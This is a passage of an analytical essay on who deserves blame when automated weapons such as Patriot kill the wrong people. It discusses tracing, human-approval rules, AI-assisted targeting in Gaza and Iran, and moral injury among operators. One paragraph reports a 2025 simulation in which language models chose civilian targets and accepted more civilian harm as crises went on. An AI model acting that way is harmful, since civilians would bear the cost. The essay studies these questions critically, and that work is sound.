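Philosophers disagree about what makes such ignorance blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that it must result from an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. On their view, John is to blame only if he skipped the sign knowing that he ought to read it. Most philosophers reject this view, which would excuse most wrongdoing because few people fail so knowingly. Others hold that a person can be to blame if they should and could have known better. In one of their cases, a mother leaves the family dog in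 a hot car while she collects her children from school, which should take a few minutes. She gets caught up in a long dispute there and forgets the dog. She meant no harm and had made no earlier mistake, but many people would still blame her.

The second standard, which investigators applied to the captain of the Gettysburg, suits armed forces better because the first rewards officers for not asking questions. But the second standard is fair only if investigators take "could" as seriously as "should". The tactical director may have forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, much as the mother forgot the dog. But the director had only seconds to act, and a missile was apparently about to land on American soldiers. Even philosophers who blame the mother accept that an overwhelming load on someone's attention can excuse them.

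### Four questions about an engagement

For a crew at a console, the two conditions come down to four questions.

1. Did the crew have time to form a judgement? Accepting a label takes a moment, but doubting it and checking takes longer.
2. Could they get independent information? A second screen that repeats the same label does not count.
3. Was refusal a real option? The formal power to hold fire means little to a crew that expects punishment for using it or believes that holding fire will kill them.
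4. Had anyone told them about known faults? A warning has to reach the crew and tell them what to do differently.

Time and refusal mainly concern control, while information and warnings mainly concern knowledge. Control and knowledge overlap, however, because a crew with no time cannot use the information it has. Some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

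### The Tornado engagement, with more time or a warning

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide by one account and less than ten seconds by another. They had almost no independent information. The software had labeled the aircraft a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, so the missing reply could not also confirm that label. With a minute, they might have been able to ask over the radio whether a friendly aircraft was on its way home, but probably not with ten seconds.

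Nobody had ordered the crew to fire, so in principle they could have held back. But they believed that a missile was heading straight for them, and the Army had taught them to engage early. If they had ten seconds, they deserve no blame. If they had a minute, they deserve at most mild criticism for failing to wait or use the radio, since they were following their training. US Central Command's finding that the crew had not been negligent is reasonable on either estimate.

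Suppose the crew had had ten minutes. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound would cover about 400 kilometres in that time, farther than most anti-radiation missiles can fly, so the delay alone would have shown that the label was probably wrong. The crew could also have asked about returning flights and watched the track descend towards an air base. If they had fired without doing any of this, they would deserve considerable blame, even if nobody had warned them about the software. The officers who held fire on the second F/A-18 in 2003 were in nearly this situation, and they checked.

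A warning can matter even if it gives the crew no extra time, because the decision rule described for the Stark and the Vincennes depends on how likely an attack is. If firing would stop the missile, a crew that thinks the symbol is right 95 per cent of the time should fire unless shooting down a friendly aircraft would be at least 19 times as bad as losing the battery. A crew that has learned the symbol is right only 5 per cent of the time should fire only if losing the battery would be more than 19 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. These numbers are illustrative, and no crew in 2003 had such figures, but they show that whether it is reasonable or reckless to fire within the same ten seconds can depend on what the crew has learned about the symbol's reliability.

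The day after Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, an F/A-18 pilot, the battery that had fired them did not fire at 15 apparent missiles. Riggs reported that the battery had lost contact with its battalion and had the authority to fire. Its commanders had no better information than the day before, but they now had a reason to doubt the tracks.

A crew that has had only a vague warning can fire by mistake and still deserve little blame. The same battery had known about false tracks since before the invasion, but according to Riggs's sources, the one that led to White's death looked highly credible and did not resemble any the soldiers had seen before.

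Useful warnings may become harder to give as weapons use machine learning. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts systems such as Patriot and Aegis, whose software follows fixed rules that engineers can trace, with machine-learning systems, which behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training. A developer may be able to tell a crew only that such a system will sometimes fail in unfamiliar conditions. A crew that gets only this general caution has a stronger excuse than one with a list of known faults. Fixed rules did not guarantee good warnings either, since Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks.

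The table gives a rough verdict for each version of the Tornado case.

| Time to decide | Clear warning about misclassification | Fair blame for firing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | No | None |
| One minute | No | Slight at most |
| Ten seconds | Yes | Some, reduced by fear and haste |
| Ten minutes | No | Considerable |
| Ten minutes | Yes | Heavy |

### Tracing blame to earlier choices

People who lack control at the moment of harm may still be responsible because of something they did earlier. Philosophers call this tracing. For example, a drunk driver who cannot brake in time may be responsible because he could have left the car at home. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober.

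Tracing is fair only if the person controlled the earlier choice, the choice contributed to the harm, and the person could have foreseen that it made such harm more likely. An operator who skips a class on false tracks and later fires on one would meet all three conditions. The sailor on the Stark who silenced the missile alarm is a harder case, because its false alarms had been distracting him from other duties.

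Tracing gives little reason to blame the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They did not cause the isolation that probably left them without the Mode 1 codes, and the Army had decided what they were taught. It is also hard to blame them for accepting the post, since soldiers assigned to Patriot before the war had heard mostly about its successes and often had little choice of posting.

The argument about accepting the post depends on how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Some philosophers think the person must foresee the kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to foresee that someone might get hurt. Everyone who joins a missile crew foresees that someone might get hurt, so the looser standard would make them all responsible for almost any error. A fairer test is whether the choice made a wrongful death more likely than a reasonable alternative would have.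 Under this test, an operator could be blamed for skipping the class but not for accepting the post.

### Trainers, designers and commanders

The same reasoning applies to people far from the console, and it often counts more heavily against them because they had months or years to decide.

Evidence of Patriot's problems had been building for a decade. The Army acknowledged, in a briefing quoted by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that earlier exercises had exposed Patriot's weakness in identifying aircraft. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reported that the military had confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case a Patriot battery with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s flying in formation. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons testing from 1994 to 2001, told the programme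 he believed the people running Patriot knew about the problem. He had an interest in showing that his office had raised the alarm, but the exercise results support his claim.

In Kuwait, Riggs watched an officer write daily reports about false tracks. The officer said the reports were going to higher command, but Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement as a result. Commanders could defend keeping Patriot in use, because withdrawing it would have exposed thousands of troops to ballistic missiles. That does not excuse the failure to tell every crew what the tests had shown. Telling them would have taken very little effort, so of all the earlier decisions this one is the easiest to blame.

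Trainers controlled less than commanders did. According to Hawley, the Army cut both the training of Patriot crews and the experience it required of them after the 1991 war. Hawley concluded that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. An instructor who had to follow a shortened syllabus has a partial excuse that the people who shortened it lack.

Whether it is fair to blame designers depends on when they worked. The engineers who gave Patriot its automatic mode could point out that the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it, a defence unavailable to those who updated the software after the failed exercises. The Ministry of Defence reported that the British board thought the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile should have been much tighter, given what was known about Iraq's weapons. Whoever approved the broad criteria for use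 in Iraq had time and information that the crew lacked.

That person is hard to name. The public record shows what the Army knew but rarely who knew it, and blame is fair only if an individual meets both conditions. A flawed acquisition process of the kind *Machine Failing* describes may involve hundreds of people who each played a small part. Tracing can therefore clear an operator without identifying anyone else to blame.

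### Accepting responsibility with the job

One objection is that ordinary excuses should not apply to soldiers, because a soldier who operates a lethal weapon has accepted responsibility for what it does, just as a captain accepts responsibility for a ship. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the duties that come with a position "role-responsibility", and one of his examples was a sea captain's duty to keep the ship safe.

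Much of this argument is sound. Soldiers do accept burdens that civilians do not, including the risk of death, and nobody can tell them exactly what will happen. Their role also explains why a Patriot operator has to answer questions about a shootdown when a passer-by who saw it does not. The argument for holding ships' captains strictly accountable also applies here, since crews who cannot blame misleading software have more reason to learn when it is likely to be wrong.

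A role makes someone responsible for doing the job properly, but Hart distinguished this from liability to blame or punishment when things go wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules and training. It is also unfair to demand what people cannot do, and Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Unlike a ship's captain, the crew did not know what the job involved when they accepted it.

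Soldiers accept unknown risks all the time, as a defender of role responsibility could point out, but agreeing to bear a hardship is different from deserving condemnation for it. A soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission may lose a leg without deserving to. The argument from role responsibility also supports holding senior officers to their own roles, which include training and warning their crews.

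In a related proposal, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high rank could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give victims someone to hold to account and place the burden on a person with enough authority to refuse to deploy the weapon. But the agreement would not show that this person was at fault for a particular death.

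### Pressing the start button

Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that an operator keeps control simply by switching the machine on. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. Its robots may adapt cleverly, but they do nothing until someone starts them, so in his view they never act in the full sense. He applies this to an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander chose to activate it, which satisfies the control condition. The commander also knew that it would operate by itself and could foresee that it might make mistakes, which satisfies the knowledge condition.

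The argument shows that people cannot avoid scrutiny by saying that the machine decided, because at some point a person chose to use it. Investigators can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

A person who activates a weapon knowing that it might fail is not necessarily to blame for the result. Every driver foresees that driving might kill someone, but we blame only those who took an unreasonable risk. Whether activating a weapon was unreasonable depends on how often it fails, how much good it does and what the person knew about both. A crew that wrongly believes its system is nearly infallible may take a terrible risk without any way of knowing it.

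Also, someone other than the operator may have switched on the weapon. A Patriot crew usually comes on shift after others have set up the system and chosen its mode. If switching on the weapon is the decisive act, the commanders who deployed it bear more of the responsibility. In semi-automatic mode the crew does decide on each shot, but then the four questions apply to that decision.

Calderonio limits the claim in a second version of the factory story, in which a part is missing and the robots redesign the car instead of stopping. If the result harms someone, he writes, it "may be too much" to make the person who pressed the button entirely responsible, because they could neither foresee nor control what happened. Military users know that weapons encounter unexpected situations, so they should expect some misidentifications. But expecting mistakes in general would not have helped the crew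 in the Tornado case recognise that particular one.

### Blame, punishment, explanation and regret

People disagree about operators partly because they treat accountability, blame and punishment as the same thing. An operator may owe an explanation without deserving blame, or deserve blame without deserving punishment.

The duty to explain is the easiest to justify. Everyone who took part in a fatal decision should say what they saw and why they acted, if only so that others can learn from it. The duty applies equally to superiors. The US Department of Defense failed in it by refusing to let GAO interview the officers who had decided on charges after the Black Hawk shootdown.

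Blame is fair only if the person had control and knowledge, either when firing or earlier. Punishment should also require proof of fault under a rule the person could have known beforehand. Authorities may also decide that a penalty would do no good, as the hearing officer did when he recommended against courts-martial for the Tarnak Farm pilots.

Operators often feel what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret, which can look like an admission of guilt. In his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any bystander, even one in the same cab, because he was the one who did it. We would try to comfort him by telling him that he was not to blame, but we would think less of him if he accepted this at once and felt nothing more. Aristotle similarly held that an act done through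 ignorance counts as involuntary only if the person later regrets it.

A blameless Patriot operator might want to apologise to an airman's family out of agent-regret. This regret is not evidence of fault, and an investigator who treats it as a confession makes a serious mistake. Other people also cannot demand it as punishment.

The table applies these distinctions to the Tornado crew, assuming that they had no more than a minute.

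| | What it requires | Tornado crew |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to explain | Having taken part in the decision | Yes |
| Blame | Control and knowledge, or an earlier fault | None or slight |
| Liability to punishment | Blame, a rule knowable in advance, and proof | No |
| Agent-regret | Having caused the harm, even without fault | Natural, but nobody can demand it |

### Blame by degrees

The two conditions can be met to different degrees, because time, information and freedom to refuse all vary. Blame should therefore rise gradually with what the operator could have done and known, instead of jumping from none to full at an exact number of seconds. It would be strange if a crew with 59 seconds deserved no blame and one with 61 deserved full condemnation.

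Blame can vary in degree even though a court must either convict or acquit. The armed forces have many milder responses than conviction, from retraining to a reprimand or removal from a post. These allow a commander to recognise a small fault without treating it as a crime. A court-martial can also consider an operator's limited time and poor information when it chooses a sentence.

Blaming a crew less because they had ten seconds to act does not automatically make anyone else more to blame. Equally, if a crew ignores a warning and fires after their commander pressed them to shoot quickly, both may deserve heavy blame. In the Tornado case, the people who knew about the misclassifications and could have warned the crews deserve more blame than the crew does, but only because of what they knew and failed to do.

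## Whether requiring a human in the loop creates accountability or scapegoats

Requiring a person to approve each attack creates accountability only if that person also has some control over the outcome and some way to know when the machine is wrong. Otherwise, the requirement mainly ensures that someone is on record as responsible. The debate about such rules centers on two phrases, "appropriate levels of human judgment" from US policy and "meaningful human control" from the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

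### What the rules ask for

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a human in the loop. The phrase dates from the first version, in 2012, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. In 2018 the US government said at UN talks that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

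The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets itself, even if an operator can override it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. But the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot in its automatic mode seems to fit that exemption, so the extra review would probably not cover the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado in 2003. Ordinary testing rules still apply to Patriot.

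The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a group of governmental experts drafts the text. Campaigners and many governments want it to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013 and that still has no agreed definition. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE (2025), instead refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which had become "control and human judgment" by the last session of 2026. Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording, according to a UN transcript, but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey's delegate said, in another UN transcript, that the words created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control.

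At the end of 2026 neither phrase was part of a binding treaty. On 21 November the CCW's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate one. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. American policy was also changing. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. In September the Pentagon announced a new command to build autonomous systems and supply them to the forces (The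 Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

### Time, information and authority

Neither text guarantees the approver a minimum time to decide. The US directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe that matches their commanders' intentions. That limits how long the weapon may act, but a person could still have only five seconds to approve the engagement.

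The directive is stricter about information, requiring an interface that is readily understandable, shows which actions the system will take by itself and gives "transparent feedback on system status". Such an interface might have prevented the shootdown of Nathan White's F/A-18 in 2003, if the tactical director really did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode. But a crew can know which mode a system is in without knowing how often it misidentifies aircraft as missiles. On that point, the directive requires only that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", which could mean telling them the measured error rate or giving them a general lecture.

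The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to do so with "appropriate care". This duty extends to commanders, which is a strength, but the directive doesn't protect operators whose care leads them to refuse. In the UN draft, the chair replaced "user" with "operator" early in 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The change was in the section describing the weapons, not the one on accountability, but "operator" suggests a person at a console more than it suggests a commander.

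Software that only proposes targets largely falls outside the American directive, which applies only to weapons. A program that produces a list of names or buildings is arguably not a weapon. If an officer accepts an item on the list and sends a guided bomb, the bomb counts as semi-autonomous because a human selected its target. This appears to hold even if the officer only glanced at the suggestion before accepting it.

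### The case for a required approver

Supporters of human approval can cite the USS John S. McCain, where no single official was responsible for making sure the helm was well designed. Hundreds of people may build, test and configure a weapon, and each can truthfully describe their own part as minor. Someone who must approve each attack cannot go unnoticed among them. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly argued that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapon, so the campaign is asking for more than a signature.

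People can also be more careful when they know they must answer for a decision. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a flight-like simulation with an automated aid that sometimes erred. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. However, they could check the aid against other instruments, so the result supports holding operators accountable when they have a way to check the automation.

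Requiring a person to approve an attack also gives someone the chance to stop it, which a fully automatic system would not. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five and that ground radar had not confirmed them. Petrov could not launch anything, but his doubts shaped what he told his superiors. In 2003, officers similarly held fire on the second F/A-18.

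International humanitarian law, the law of war, places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines, according to a Reuters interview with the chair of the UN expert group, published by ThePrint. Requiring human approval gives a court someone to question about what they knew and intended. But under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who honestly mistook an unlawful target for a lawful one has generally not committed it. Human approval therefore helps investigations and military discipline more than it helps war crimes trials.

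### The rubber stamp

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, makes the main case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, most of them for civilian decisions. Some ban decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence shows people cannot do the job these policies give them, because they fail to spot bad advice from algorithms and often overrule good advice. He argues that the policies still reassure the public, which lets governments adopt faulty tools and lets the agencies and vendors behind them avoid responsibility.

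In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe a trap in which lawmakers add a human to an automated process and assume that the result will combine the strengths of both. It can instead combine the weaknesses of both and add new ones at the handover. The human may be there for different reasons, such as correcting errors, slowing the process down, preserving people's dignity or taking the liability. A person well placed for one of these roles may be useless in another, so the professors want lawmakers to state the role and design the system around it. An approver who must take the liability but cannot correct errors is in a moral crumple zone by design.

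In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) reviews existing research on drone swarms in disaster response, without adding new data. He describes how a sound principle such as human control can become a checklist, and then a prompt on the operator's screen. The operator keeps formal responsibility but loses the practical means to interrupt or disagree.

These critics do not want machines to decide alone. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt a tool. The critics and supporters of a human in the loop disagree about what to do while that evidence is missing. Supporters can reply that a weak check still catches some errors, which is right if the weapon would be in use anyway but wrong if the human's presence is what persuades a government to deploy it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly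 for weapons, but in the car experiments described earlier, people blamed the machine less when a human supervised it.

There is a simple way to detect rubber-stamping. Let *e* be the share of proposed targets that are wrong and *r* the share that reviewers reject. Reviewers cannot have removed more wrong targets than they rejected in total, so among the approved targets the share that is wrong is at least

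(*e* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers reject 2 per cent of its proposals, at least 8 of every 98 approved targets are wrong, or about 8 per cent. An auditor can show this without re-examining any strikes. But a 10 per cent rejection rate would not show that reviewers are catching the errors, because they may be rejecting correct proposals.

The crews who accepted a machine's label in the shootdowns mostly escaped punishment, so these cases support the rubber-stamp criticism better than the claim that approvers get punished. But naming an approver can focus an inquiry on that person even if no penalty follows.

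### Twenty seconds in Gaza

AI-assisted target selection strains the rule in a different way, by multiplying the number of approvals. The best-known account is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as a system that rated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group, based on patterns resembling those of known members. It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

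The army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system about 90 per cent accurate and then let officers adopt its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since a woman's name would indicate an error.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts had to conduct "independent examinations" to verify that each target met the legal definitions. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account. Both could be partly true, because the officers were describing what they did, which may have differed from the rules the military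 described.

The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had to decide quickly because they believed a missile was about to hit them, but the analysts checking names in Gaza faced no such threat. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, or a month of eight-hour days for about 77 analysts. This rough calculation leaves out the work of locating people and estimating civilian harm, and some targets may have been urgent. But it suggests that longer checks were mostly a matter of staffing and priorities, which commanders control.

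Abraham's account is also a warning against relying on any single safeguard. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, the officers reportedly knew the error rate, but this helped them little because they had no time to find out which tenth of the names was wrong. The known error rate does count against the people who approved the procedure because, according to the sources, they accepted in advance that about one target in ten would be a mistake.

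No officer is publicly known to have been disciplined for approving a target from Lavender. In the same period, on 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen. Within days the military had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders, including the general in charge of Southern Command. There is no evidence that AI chose that target. The military punished more senior officers than in most of the American cases, but its speed and willingness to do so may have been partly because most of the victims were foreigners. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The allegations, which they reject, include responsibility as superiors for attacks on civilians, but do not concern the use of AI.

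### Approvals in the 2026 Iran war

Much less is public about the 2026 Iran war. A Bloomberg story published by NDTV reported that the US military had used AI tools, including Anthropic's, in its Iran operations. The story contained no testimony on how long officers took to approve targets, so it gives no figure to compare with the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

Bloomberg reported a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, that killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon had announced an investigation, but Bloomberg reported no findings or penalties and did not link the strike to an AI recommendation. Several targeting experts hoped that more automation would help prevent such errors, for instance by checking targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Having the machine check the human in this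 way is a better use of both if the checks are reliable.

Bloomberg reported mainly on a revision of American targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April without public disclosure. The new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions (a human in the loop) to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). A Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI did not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the new text concerns future systems and the official's assurance covers only "critical" decisions.

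Anthropic had by then fallen out with the Pentagon. The company insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The doctrine warns of "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tool they use. It thus places responsibility above the operator. Bloomberg reported that the doctrine lacks the ethical guidelines it says such systems require.

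### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which depends on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. They apply it to the whole system of people and machines and set two conditions for control, neither of which requires anyone to press a button.

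**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The commanders in Iraq wanted Patriot to destroy missiles and spare friendly aircraft. In the Tornado case, its software responded to a flight profile and a missing IFF reply, which are only rough signs of what the commanders cared about. The crew's approval did not correct this because they were looking at the software's conclusion, so the system failed to track even with a human in the loop.

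Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In 2003, the testers who knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft were not the crews who fired it, so it is hard to name anyone among the many people involved who meets both conditions. If Abraham's sources are right about Lavender, tracing works better there, because the officers who approved its use knew the error rate and had the authority to change the procedure.

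By this standard, human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. A defensive gun that fires by itself could be under meaningful control if its designers and commanders understood it and confined it to places where its targets could only be missiles. A targeting cell that approves a name every 20 seconds might not exercise meaningful control, even though people make each decision.

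The account's tracing condition requires only one responsible person, so it does not help divide blame among a designer, a general and an operator. An institution could also train one officer thoroughly, put them nominally in charge and claim that the condition was met. Tracking is a matter of degree, and the definition does not specify how well a system must respond to reasons to count as controlled, so the account is more useful for showing that a claim of control is false than for confirming that a system is controlled.

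### What makes an approver accountable

These cases and arguments imply six conditions for a human in the loop to create accountability. The approver needs enough time to check the recommendation and independent information to check it against. They must be able to refuse without penalty, since an officer whose career depends on the number of approvals is not free to say no. They must know how often the system errs in similar conditions. There must be a record of what they saw and when, so that they don't have only their word to dispute an account others reconstructed with hindsight. Finally, the people who set the pace, staffing, display and acceptable error rate must answer for those choices.

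If any of the first four falls short, the approver should bear less of the blame. Without the last two, the approver is still likely to take blame that belongs to others.

| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Time | Suggestive: the officers who held fire on the second F/A-18 had longer to decide, but nobody varied the time deliberately |
| Independent information | Some laboratory support: accountable people relied on a faulty aid less when they could check it |
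| Refusal without penalty | No known test with people approving attacks |
| Disclosed error rates | Laboratory tests, with mixed results |
| Records of what the operator saw | Proven useful in inquiries, though not in controlled tests |
| Answerability for those who set the conditions | Rare in practice, so its effect is unknown |

Researchers have tested disclosure most directly. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands gave participants in a simulation an imperfect aid for telling friend from foe. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when told how reliable it was. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated aid. After seeing it make mistakes, participants distrusted even a reliable aid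 unless they had an explanation of why it might err. But the explanation increased their reliance even when that was unwarranted. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 review by Ahmed, Anni and Rony, describes a similar paradox in medicine, where detailed explanations from an AI can overload clinicians and make them more inclined to accept its advice. Telling approvers a machine's error rate may therefore help them more than a persuasive account of how it reasons.

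A reliable error rate may be hard to supply. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three general-purpose language models through 90 simulated crises. All of them chose some civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. One averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and another 0.90. The average score for the civilian harm that the models accepted also rose, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These were older commercial models in an invented war, so the figures are weak evidence about any fielded system. But they show that an error rate measured with one model, early in a crisis, could mislead an officer who uses another model or is several days into the fighting.

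Records have been used the longest. Investigators could check the crew's testimony about Iran Air 655 against the data tapes from the USS Vincennes, but they had no recordings from the Patriot units that shot down White's F/A-18. A useful record for AI-assisted targeting would also include the time spent on each approval and the number of refusals, which would allow the audit described above.

The law offers little help with the last condition. Military commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. But if an approver made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to be liable for. Armies would have to use other means, such as removing officers who set an impossible pace or publishing findings that name them. Disciplining an approver is much easier, but the World Central Kitchen reprimands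 show that a government can discipline more senior officers when it wants to.

In missile defence, operators often cannot have enough time to make a considered judgement, because a battery may have seconds to act. Treating their approval as the main source of accountability would therefore be misleading. The important decisions come earlier, when someone chooses the automatic mode, approves the criteria for classifying a target as a missile or decides that a battery may operate alone. If the rules required a named officer to sign for each of those decisions, with the known error rates attached, an inquiry into a shootdown could begin with someone who had time to consider the decision.

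## Moral injury among operators after lethal errors

An operator who kills the wrong people by mistake may suffer long after the inquiry ends, whether or not anyone punishes them. Clinicians call some of this suffering moral injury, a term they use for suffering over either what people have done themselves or what those in authority have done to them.

### Two accounts of moral injury

*Moral Injury* (Shay, 2014) defines the condition as a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist, took the idea from the stories of Vietnam veterans he treated for 20 years at a Boston clinic, and from the *Iliad*, in which the commander Agamemnon publicly seizes the prize of honour belonging to Achilles, his best warrior. People betrayed in this way stop trusting others and come to expect harm and humiliation from them.

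*Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) defines moral injury as the lasting harm that comes from committing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. Its examples include honest mistakes, such as killing a civilian believed to be an insurgent. In a 2003 survey it cites, 20 per cent of American soldiers and Marines said they had been responsible for the death of a non-combatant.

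Shay accepts both accounts and thinks one injury can lead to the other. He gives the example of a Marine whose superior betrays him by ordering him to leave a wounded friend behind, and who then betrays his friend by obeying.

Neither account matches post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which clinicians have mostly explained by fear. Shay describes PTSD as the persistence of habits, such as constant alertness, that made sense when other people were trying to kill you. Litz and colleagues review studies of Vietnam veterans in which taking part in atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance but not with constant alertness. In one study, guilt alone accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in intrusive memories and avoidance. In another, veterans who had killed but seen light combat had more PTSD symptoms than veterans who had seen heavy combat but not killed. This suggests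 that killing can do harm even without much danger, which is relevant to people who fire from a cabin or a ship's control room. But the studies relied on veterans' memories, and the atrocities some of them examined are very different from an operator's mistake.

Shay disagrees about alertness. In his clinical experience, the body reacts to a leader's betrayal much as it does to a physical attack.

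| | PTSD | Moral injury from one's own act | Moral injury from betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | Danger to life | Doing, failing to prevent or witnessing a wrong | A wrong by someone in authority |
| Main feelings | Fear | Guilt and shame | Anger and distrust |
| Constant alertness | Common | Apparently not typical | Yes, according to Shay |
| Possible form after a shootdown | The crew thought a missile was about to hit them | The crew learn that they killed friendly airmen | The crew learn that their superiors knew of the fault and blamed them anyway |

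The Patriot crews of 2003 could in principle have suffered all three. They might have felt betrayed when a general criticised them for trusting the system, which the Army had trained them to do. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* cites research suggesting that soldiers often blame themselves and others at the same time.

An operator may feel betrayed even when the blame is fair. For example, a pilot who ignored an order to hold fire may feel that his service has abandoned him. Shay's definition of moral injury requires a betrayal of what is right, so a deserved reprimand would not count as one.

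*Moral injury research at a crossroads* argues that Litz and colleagues' work shifted attention from relations between people to conflict within the individual. This shift carries a risk for blamed operators, because a clinic that treats only their guilt may, like a narrow inquiry, reduce an organisation's failure to one person's problem.

### What the crews have said

The crew of the Vincennes came home to balloons and a Navy band a few months after shooting down Iran Air 655. Captain Will Rogers said the crew had been "devastated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*. He had gone over the seconds of the shootdown "a thousand times", but he insisted that his decisions were correct.

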